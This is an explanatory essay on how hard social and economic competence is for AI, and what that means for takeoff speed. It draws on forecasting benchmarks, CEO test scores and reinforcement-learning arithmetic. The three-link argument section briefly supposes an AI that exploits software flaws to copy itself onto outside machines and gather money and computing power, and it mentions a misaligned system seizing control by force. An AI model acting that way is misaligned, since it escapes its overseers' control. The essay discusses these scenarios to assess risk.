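# How hard social and economic competence is for general AI systems, and what that means for takeoff speed

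## What is the question, and why does it matter?

A general AI system can do most kinds of cognitive task. People who study the future of AI disagree about how well such systems will handle social and economic tasks, such as running a firm, winning a supplier's trust, or carrying out a plan among people who have their own plans. Some expect these to be among the last things AI learns to do well, and often conclude that AI will transform the world slowly, or that an AI system would struggle to gain power against people's wishes. Others think AI will pick up these skills much as it picked up programming. Still others think the skills matter less than they seem to, because AI could advance very quickly, or become dangerous, without them.

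Much of the disagreement stems from how soon and how clearly people can tell whether a piece of work has succeeded. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unsettled since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step of an argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in just under 28 minutes. The people who maintain Lean's main library certified the result the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). However hard the proof was to find, people could confirm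 within a day that it was right, without having to trust Alpöge.

Someone who opens a shop must find premises, negotiate a lease, hire staff, set prices, and reconsider those prices when a competitor cuts theirs. A year can easily pass before the accounts show whether any of this worked. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 84.2% of the retail establishments that opened in the year to March 2013 were still operating after one year, 58.3% after five years and 41.7% after ten, though those still operating were not necessarily profitable.

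Business results depend partly on luck. *Predicting new venture survival and growth* (Coad, Frankish and colleagues, 2016) followed 6,579 British start-ups through their bank accounts for up to ten years. It started from a model in which sales take a random walk. The logarithm of a firm's size each year equals the previous year's plus a random shock, and the firm closes when its resources fall below some minimum. In this model, a firm with more cash lasts longer even if its owner is no better at trading. The data fitted the model fairly well. The recorded information about the firms explained roughly 27 to 37% of the variation in sales growth in their second year, but only 13 to 22% by the tenth. Most of that came from how the firms used their accounts, such as how often they overdrew. Without the banking data, the other recorded facts, including the founder's age, education and experience,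 the industry and the region, together explained 3 to 7%.

We can't attribute the whole remainder to luck. Bank records don't show whether an owner is good with customers, and, as Coad and colleagues point out, fierce competition between equally capable firms would also produce results that look like chance. So we can't use these figures to estimate what forecasters call irreducible error, the error that remains however good the predictor is, because the outcome is partly chance. The figures do support the more modest claim that one good year at one shop is weak evidence of skill, whether a person or an AI system ran it.

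### The skills in question

Real-world competence here means the ability to achieve chosen results in social and economic settings, through other people and institutions, over weeks or longer. This excludes manual dexterity, which is a robotics problem, and a single clever conversation that has no later effect.

Social and economic competence covers at least four abilities, which do not always go together. One is predicting events, such as whether enough people will walk down the street in February to keep a shop open. Another is completing commissioned work, such as a floor plan or an advertisement, which a client specifies in a brief and then accepts or sends back. A third is managing an enterprise, which is harder to define because nobody writes a brief. The manager has to notice what needs doing, divide limited money among competing uses, and deal with the consequences of earlier decisions.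 The fourth is influencing people, such as persuading a landlord to lower the rent or a good employee to stay.

Skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at a related one, in people or in AI systems. Many good forecasters would make poor managers, and a good negotiator may be unable to deliver what the contract promised. When an AI system draws an excellent floor plan on commission, we still don't know whether it could have chosen the site, and when it persuades a customer to buy, we still don't know whether the business can afford the discount it offered.

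In late 2026, AI ability is very uneven across this range. It is strong in mathematics, as Alpöge's proof illustrates, and in software. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the everyday work of the research institute Epoch AI and found them better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended tasks that require judgment. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports that AI work on commissioned freelance projects, from architecture to animation, was below professional quality in most cases but improving rapidly.

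Two more terms help explain why the shop might be harder for AI than the proof. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a browser, email or a payment card. Unlike a chatbot that only advises a shopkeeper, an agent places the order itself and has to deal with what arrives. The horizon is the time, or the number of steps, between an action and the result by which people judge it. When the horizon is short, a learner can try, fail and adjust thousands of times a day. If the horizon is a year, the learner has few results to learn from, and each one follows hundreds of decisions, any of which might have caused it.

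AI researchers also use "time horizon" to mean the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can reliably complete. A task can be long by this measure without having a long time horizon in the sense used here. For example, it might take a professional forty hours but have a result that anyone can check immediately.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down. A shopkeeper knows which supplier always delivers late, and can tell from a customer's voice that she won't be back. Language models learn largely from text, so tacit knowledge is an obvious place to look for gaps in their abilities. We don't yet know how much of it they can reconstruct from what people did write, and the answer affects how hard social and economic competence will be for them.

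### Two kinds of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last months, a slow one decades. It is less obvious what has to speed up during that time. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, usefully separates capability takeoff, which is about what AI systems can do, from impact takeoff, which is about how much AI changes the world, for example through economic growth.

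For capabilities, Davidson mostly counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task is weighted by the share of pay that people earned by doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and an organisation that made it a priority could rearrange its work within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people now doing the task. The measure doesn't require anyone to actually adopt the AI.

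When takeoff is measured by AI's impact, the starting point might be AI that adds about $5 trillion a year to world output. The end point is a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. One of Davidson's measures is the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Another comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In Davidson's historical figures, the most recent doubling took about 19 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth.

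A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. If AI systems became superb within two years, but regulation and safety worries kept them out of most workplaces and these barriers came down only over decades, capability takeoff would be fast and impact takeoff slow. Impact takeoff could be the faster of the two if firms adopted each new generation of AI more quickly than the last. In Davidson's extreme case, rules prevent nearly all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system, one whose aims its developers did not intend, suddenly takes control by force.

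Real-world competence affects growth in capabilities and growth in impact differently. Growth in capabilities depends heavily on code, experiments and chips, and much of that work happens inside a few companies. Growth in impact depends on hiring, contracts, regulators and customers, where there are more potential bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become. If an AI system could do everything needed to open a shop in one afternoon except get the lease signed, the shop still couldn't open until the landlord signed. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that the hardest problems constrain what AI can transform, and that social and economic hurdles may limit its impact even if technical progress continues.

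Davidson defines the end point of capability takeoff as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks. Managing staff and bargaining with suppliers are cognitive tasks, so a completed takeoff includes real-world competence by definition. The interesting question is whether AI could get most of the way to that end point quickly without such competence, perhaps by automating AI research first and acquiring the social skills near the end.

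People also use "takeoff speed" to mean different things, so two people can agree that takeoff will be "fast" while expecting different events. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, uses the term only for economic growth and calls runaway growth in capabilities an "intelligence explosion". According to its summary, the economist Robin Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks or months without an intelligence explosion, while Christiano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expect explosive growth in both the economy and capabilities.

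Speed matters mainly because it sets how long people have to react. In a slower takeoff, clear evidence of danger is likely to appear longer before the point of no return, and researchers have more time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. A faster takeoff leaves less time for the technology to spread, which raises the chance that one company or state gains a decisive lead. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two kinds of takeoff, and the harder to forecast. He also warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. That lag could be long if AI is much better at research than at commerce, and a government that waited for growth figures to move before acting would be relying on the wrong indicator.

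### An argument with three links

Power-seeking here means gaining or keeping resources and influence in order to reach a goal, without the consent of the people responsible for the system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and others have argued that capable agents might have reasons to seek power whatever their final goals. Many people find the shop comforting because they think an AI that cannot even keep a small business going must be some way from running the world.

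Spelled out, the comforting argument has three links:

1. Real-world competence is hard for AI to acquire.
2. A fast takeoff needs real-world competence.
3. Gaining power against people's wishes needs real-world competence.

If the claims about difficulty and takeoff are both true, takeoff will be slow. If the claims about difficulty and power are both true, attempts at power-seeking will mostly fail. Each conclusion needs two claims, so showing that AI is bad at business does not establish either conclusion. Even if the argument is sound, its conclusions hold only until AI becomes competent, and a delay of six months would reassure hardly anyone.

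The claim about difficulty could be wrong if AI systems learn social skills from the written record, practise them in simulations, or pool the experience of thousands of copies at work in different places. It could also be wrong if the human standard is low. More than half of those American shops, which were run by people, had closed within ten years. An AI system could have an advantage in commerce without mastering it, by doing somewhat better than its human competitors or about as well for much less money.

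The claim about takeoff is more plausible for impact than for capabilities. If AI research offers enough problems with quick, checkable results, capabilities could rise a lot while the rest of the economy changes little. The claim about power depends on which routes to power exist. Winning an election or building a loyal organisation takes skill with people, but breaking into computers may take very little. People might also hand over control because the system is useful, or be paid to supply the skills it lacks.

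Someone can consistently accept the claim about difficulty and reject the other two. For example, an engineer at an AI company might let the company's best system run the office café. The system orders far too much milk, gives a discount to anyone who asks, and loses money for three months. The engineer concludes that AI lacks real-world competence and will for years. But the same system also writes most of the code for its successor and tests changes overnight, so the engineer still expects a fast capability takeoff. The system is also good at finding flaws in software, and the engineer worries that it could copy itself onto outside machines and gain money and computing power there without persuading anyone.

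Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) is compatible with this view. Kokotajlo argued that people could lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI before world economic growth noticeably speeds up, so growth is a poor measure of how close the danger is. The argument does not require AI to be bad at business, and Kokotajlo did not regard it as conclusive. But if that order of events is possible, the café's losses are evidence about how hard commerce is for AI, not evidence of safety. Whether AI could speed up its own development depends on how AI research works, and whether it could take power depends on how well people have secured their computers and institutions.

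## Does an unpredictable world limit what greater intelligence can achieve?

Some people expect AI to have only a small advantage in business and politics because the future there is too uncertain for anyone, however intelligent, to plan far ahead. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make this argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), where their first claim is that being better at processing information helps less over longer horizons.

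Barak and Edelman use weather forecasting as an analogy. A large computer simulation predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb such as "the same as today". Its advantage shrinks with each further day, and for a date next summer it can do no better than the long-run average. They expect most complicated human affairs to behave similarly. Prediction error rises with the horizon until it levels off at the error of some simple rule, and beyond that point extra ability doesn't improve predictions. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions that fall between those a rule of thumb can answer and those nobody can answer.

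Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, whereas a company can only find out whether a ten-year strategy works by following it. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and they doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an edge. They argue only that AI's advantage lies outside long-term planning, not that AI can't do it.

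### Do chief executives need to be clever?

Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled for men in various occupations. The average score is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, and mayors 6.2. Yet those chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Their average score was 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to running a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

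The scores describe who gets the job, which is only indirect evidence of what would make a firm succeed. Medical schools choose students largely by their marks, while company boards also look for ambition, ease with investors and experience in the trade, and knowing a board member helps a candidate. Suppose boards drew their chief executives from the most suitable 0.1% of men, and suitability had a correlation of just 0.25 with the test. The chosen men would then average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, almost exactly the Swedish figure. So the data are consistent with this kind of ability helping a chief executive somewhat, along with many other things.

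In that world, a man ten standard deviations above the mean on the test would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, if the relationship held that far out. No such man has been observed, so we can't tell from the data whether it would hold. We also can't learn much from the data about abilities the test doesn't measure, such as reading a firm's entire history of contracts in one morning.

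In the same table, chief executives' average score rises with firm size, a pattern Barak and Edelman don't discuss. It goes from 5.8 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 at medium-sized firms and 6.7 at the largest. If bigger firms have longer horizons and more people to coordinate, the claim might imply the opposite. Chief executives' high pay is also ambiguous, because a slightly better decision at a very large firm can be worth a fortune, so boards might pay a great deal for a small difference in skill.

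Barak and Edelman anticipate the reply that firms may be choosing their chief executives badly. They doubt that companies would keep passing over cleverer candidates who would do better, given how much chief executives earn. But this assumes boards can learn which chief executives are good, and they also argue that long-term strategies are hard to judge, even in hindsight. The British start-up data suggested that a firm's results are a noisy guide to its owner's skill. If boards get little usable feedback, they could keep making the same mistake for a long time.

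The weather analogy is stronger than the test scores, though it supports a gradual decline in the returns to skill rather than a hard limit. In the simplest models of chaos, a small error in measuring the present grows by a constant factor in each period. If the error doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days, and extending it by ten days requires measuring 32 times as precisely. That is expensive, but Barak and Edelman note that accuracy has improved considerably with better technology.

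Managers, unlike meteorologists, can also change what they are predicting. A shopkeeper who can't forecast the price of coffee can sign a contract that fixes it, and one who can't forecast demand can order a small batch first. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes the writer Carissa Véliz's observation that the one sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there. An AI system might therefore do well over long periods without predicting far ahead, by reacting quickly, keeping reserves and narrowing other people's choices.

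### Are trained people already near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable prediction in 2025, which Scott Alexander quotes on the blog Astral Codex Ten. They expect relatively few real-world cognitive tasks to be like chess, where AI far surpasses people. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interest.

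Narayanan and Kapoor expect greater ability to give only a small advantage in forecasting events such as elections, even a month ahead. They think trained people already forecast these events nearly as well as possible, because most of the remaining error is irreducible. Barak and Edelman instead expect the advantage to fade as the forecast horizon lengthens.

Testing this requires scoring forecasts, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

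Suppose a candidate's true probability of winning is 0.7. A perfect forecaster, who knows that probability but not the result, says 0.7 and can expect a score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

A forecaster who says 0.6 can expect

0.7 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.112 + 0.108 = 0.22.

In general, when the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The first term is irreducible error, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the odds. In this example, irreducible error accounts for 0.21 of both scores. Being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores just 0.04 worse than someone who knows the true probability. Large differences in skill can therefore produce very small differences in score.

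They are also hard to detect. The forecaster who says 0.6 gets a better score than the perfect forecaster whenever the candidate loses, which is 30% of the time. The perfect forecaster's expected lead would reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 340 independent questions like this one. Few forecasting contests have that many questions that both people and machines have answered.

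It is also unclear how much forecasting error is irreducible, because that depends on what a forecaster could find out. Someone who reads the newspapers might give the favorite a 0.7 chance of winning in each of many elections, while someone who also studies local registration records might be able to sort those elections into two equal groups, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The second forecaster's expected score is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17, so 0.04 of the newspaper reader's 0.21 came from missing information. Nobody can measure the remaining chance directly, but when a forecaster reliably does better than everyone before, the improvement shows that at least that much of the earlier error was reducible.

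### ForecastBench and its critics

Tetlock's early research found that experts were barely better than random guessing at predicting political and economic events. He later identified a small group who did much better, whom he called superforecasters. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters.

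Half of ForecastBench's questions are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often concern one-off events. The institute considers market questions in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before.

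In October 2025, the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). A later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of AI progress. Extending the trend gave parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

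AI systems reached parity slightly earlier than that central estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards what is stale or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. The p-value for the comparison with superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

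These tests don't show a difference, but that doesn't establish that there is none. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In early results on dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

ForecastBench now reports results on an index that runs from 50 for someone who always forecasts 50% to 100 for a perfect forecaster, using the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier). According to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8 when he wrote. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored a little over 61. Even the superforecasters and the best AI system were closer to guessing than to perfect foresight. This could mean that the world is mostly unpredictable or that nobody is very good at predicting it yet, and the index can't be used to distinguish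 between the two.

The human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so comparing the scores requires a statistical adjustment, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams consistently beat individuals in randomised trials. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was particularly about teams.

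In a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters also pointed out that an AI system might beat the human score by luck. The institute tests new systems every two weeks, and each test is another chance for that to happen.

Perhaps the most serious worry is that the systems see prediction markets' prices before they answer questions from those markets. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents is roughly a forecast of 36%, which combines the opinions of people with money at stake. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, so it could have done nearly as well by copying them.

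The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how much forecasters improve on these prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the prices the forecasters had seen, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on the index without the prices, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with them. Submitting the prices unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

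Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing a real edge over the market, scoring 76.6 and 75.6 on market questions. Each beat the market at conventional levels of significance if we test only those two, which Dominus considers fair because other people had already singled them out. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, so the prices gave AI no unfair advantage over them. But the result shows only that people and AI improved by similar amounts on a forecast that somebody else had supplied. There was also little room for improvement on about half the questions, where the market already put the probability within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

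The Financial Times ran a related test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI system predicted these decisions as well as the market but no better, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

The institute promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 scores. Harford wrote in his column in mid-October that the institute was still collecting them, and it does not seem to have published results by early December.

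### Contests against people forecasting now

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human scores by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions at the same time in its FutureEval tournaments. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and scores the bot team relative to the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

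| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---:|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead over the bots at Metaculus as a reason to doubt the ForecastBench result, but that lead has since almost disappeared. The bots made no visible progress for the first four seasons, and then the summer difference was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935).

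The best individual forecasters were still people, with nine of the ten professionals beating every bot in spring and four doing so in summer. The bots' results also depended on choosing good ones, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Metaculus's details of the spring contest suggest that the bots did better than the professionals at estimating numbers, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and worse at yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. But the samples were small, with only 99 shared questions across all types.

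Anyone can enter the separate Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete as individuals. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup closes on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it has no winner yet.

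Luck has a large effect on the results of a single Cup. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and another Preseen bot had dropped to 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes these results as more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. One reason to expect this was that AI lacks the tacit knowledge people gain from experience. De Neufville now thinks judgment based on that knowledge matters less than it seemed to, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take them too long. An AI system can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents on the Ethiopian election board's website.

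### Why a draw doesn't settle it

In the July post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as a good test of whether the human level is special. It would support the idea of a ceiling if AI forecasters reached that level and then stopped improving, and would rule out a ceiling there if they kept improving until they were well ahead of the best people. He expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

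The bots may be approaching a ceiling or about to pass the professionals. A rise from −20 to −1 and then to roughly zero fits either possibility, and the change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Continued gains would be stronger evidence than a plateau. If AI systems consistently beat teams of professionals by a clear margin on new questions, some of the professionals' remaining error must have been reducible. A plateau could have causes other than irreducible error. Systems that rely on market prices might stay close to those prices, and a contest with 100 questions might be too small to detect real progress. The human standard is also rising, because top forecasters already use AI for research. If people and AI improve together, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI never gets far ahead, even though both forecast much better than people did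 in 2025.

In forecasting AI, at least, human error was clearly not all chance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, so superforecasters could have avoided some of their error with knowledge that other people had. However, AI forecasters also underestimated progress. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous list of mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, that year. One surprise can't refute a 5% forecast, but Todd found errors in the same direction across many forecasts.

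Even a decisive win for the bots in these contests would leave Barak and Edelman's claim largely untested, because the contests cover only weeks or months. All the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament had answers by May. Testing the claim directly would mean comparing AI's lead over trained people at one month, one year and five years to see whether it shrinks, with similar people answering similar questions at each horizon. The five-year results would arrive in the 2030s.

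Good plans also depend on answers to what forecasters call conditional questions (questions with an "if" in them), which these contests mostly leave out. For example, a manager wants to know whether sales will fall next year, but also how much they would fall if the firm raised its prices, compared with if it didn't.

By November 2026, Alexander judged that AI equalled or beat top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI still trailed superforecasters on conditional questions but was likely to improve gradually.

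Conditional forecasts are hard to score because we only see what happened after the choice somebody made. A firm that raises its prices never sees the sales it would have made at the old ones. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can then compare a forecast with the outcomes of many games played from the same position. A game is much simpler than an economy, but AI's relative performance on ordinary and conditional questions may carry over to real economies.

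### Small advantages can pay

The small difference between 0.21 and 0.22 in the election example could be worth a great deal to a trader. Suppose the market price matches the less skilled forecast, so a contract paying $1 if the candidate wins costs 60 cents. Someone who knows that the true probability is 0.7 can buy it with an expected profit of 10 cents, a return of about 17%. If this trader stakes a quarter of the available money on each such bet, the share that maximises long-run growth, the money doubles about every 32 bets, ignoring fees. Each bet still has a 30% chance of losing, but over hundreds of bets the luck tends to average out and the advantage compounds.

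One founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is almost 16 doublings, which would take the imaginary trader about 500 successive bets. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25% with investments chosen so that their value didn't depend on whether the overall market rose or fell. These are the founders' own accounts, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it at a conference. Alexander believed them, though he accepted that the stock-market result might have been luck.

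Such profits don't require better judgment than the best people have. A skilled person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and several more to work out a good forecast, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Alexander asked one commercial system about the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes and gave an estimate of 7%, for $8. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. As far as anyone can tell, the AI's forecast was no better, but at $8 per forecast, someone can afford to ask many more questions.

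When Alexander asked whether the Kalshi trader could multiply its money by the same factor again, the founder said no. The system had already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and rivals with similar systems were starting to compete for what was left. Market size and equally capable competitors stopped the growth, not irreducible error. The same two constraints could limit AI's gains in other kinds of business.

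Someone opening a single shop can't rely on averages in this way. The owner signs one lease, on one street, and may go bankrupt before a small advantage in judgment shows. A retail chain choosing sites for several hundred branches is more like the trader, and an AI system advising thousands of shops at once would be too.

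## Can AI learn to act well in society without years of experience?

An AI system that forecasts no better than a good human could still become a better shopkeeper if it learned more from each month of trading. But shopkeepers usually learn by running a shop, which is slow. People disagree about how much of this experience AI can skip or gather faster than humans do.

AI has learned fastest where trials are quick and easy to run. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. If each trial were a year of running a shop, collecting that many results would take a million shops a century.

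An AI can retry a failed proof after losing only a little computing time, but when a shop fails, someone can lose their savings, and the owner can't go back and make a different decision. An agent that misleads a supplier will also find it hard to regain the supplier's trust. Other people adapt too. A discount that brings in customers in March may do nothing in May if the shop across the road matches it in April.

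### Tacit and local knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how we do it. A shopkeeper who knows from a customer's voice that the customer won't be back has the same kind of tacit knowledge.

In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about knowledge that is easy to state but scattered. His examples include an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities and a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. He argued against central planning because no planner could gather all these facts in time to use them, whereas market prices let people respond to changes without learning their causes.

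Tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle for AI than it sounds, because a language model can learn an unstated rule from enough examples of people following it, as it does with grammar and tone. General training can't supply local knowledge, such as which flat on a particular street will be empty next month, but an agent with access to the right inbox might find out at once. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster notes that an AI worker could read a firm's entire message history and shared files in minutes, though these would cover only what the staff had typed.

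Patel also describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist thought AI would struggle with one part of her work, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. It wouldn't be worth building one training process for the way a particular lab prepares its slides and another for the lab's next small task, but a new employee can learn both without a custom training process.

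### The arithmetic of dead ends

Barak and Edelman make a more mathematical argument about learning over long horizons. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training adjusts it to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end from which no reward is possible. If the steps are independent, the chance of reaching the end and learning something useful is

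(1 − p)^H.

| Steps before the reward | 5% chance of a dead end per step | 1% chance per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 500 | less than one in 100 billion | 0.7% |

With a 0.6% chance of success per attempt, the learner needs about 170 attempts on average to see one success. A program might play that many rounds of a computer game in an afternoon, but few people would fund 170 shops if they expected nearly all of them to fail. Barak and Edelman point out that the game-playing program AlphaZero avoided much of this difficulty because chess allows few moves in each position and a program can return to a position to try a different move.

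The table also shows that cutting p, the risk at each step, from 5% to 1% raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 0.6% to 37%. A system that starts with reasonable judgment therefore needs far less practice than one that starts with none. The calculation also treats every dead end as final, but people often repair business mistakes. If the system could recover from half of its dead ends, the 0.6% would become 8%. But a shopkeeper may not notice a dead end, because customers who decide never to come back rarely say so.

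Barak and Edelman conclude that there will be powerful AI systems trained on short-term objectives, even if people then use them for long projects. The standard example is a language model, which learns by predicting the next small piece of text. Since they wrote in 2022, AI companies have added a great deal of reinforcement learning to training. Patel describes an industry that builds practice environments for this, where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. These tasks have longer horizons than predicting a word, but much shorter ones than a year of trading.

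Training on longer tasks also takes more computing power. In an earlier essay, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel noted that if a task takes an agent two hours, developers must run it for two hours before they can tell whether it succeeded. He later cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Ord based this estimate on a few published charts, and Patel says there is no well-fitted public trend to check it against.

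### How far can reading replace experience?

The obvious way to lower p is to learn from other people's mistakes. People have written about failed businesses, awkward negotiations and quarrels with landlords, and language models have been trained on an enormous amount of this writing.

Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 10 pages a day. That is about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), or 2 million a year. They compare this with a model trained on a trillion tokens, which they say would take a worker 5 million years to read or hear. Dividing a trillion by 2 million actually gives 500,000 years, but that still supports their point that a model's basic abilities come mostly from its original training, with little added on the job.

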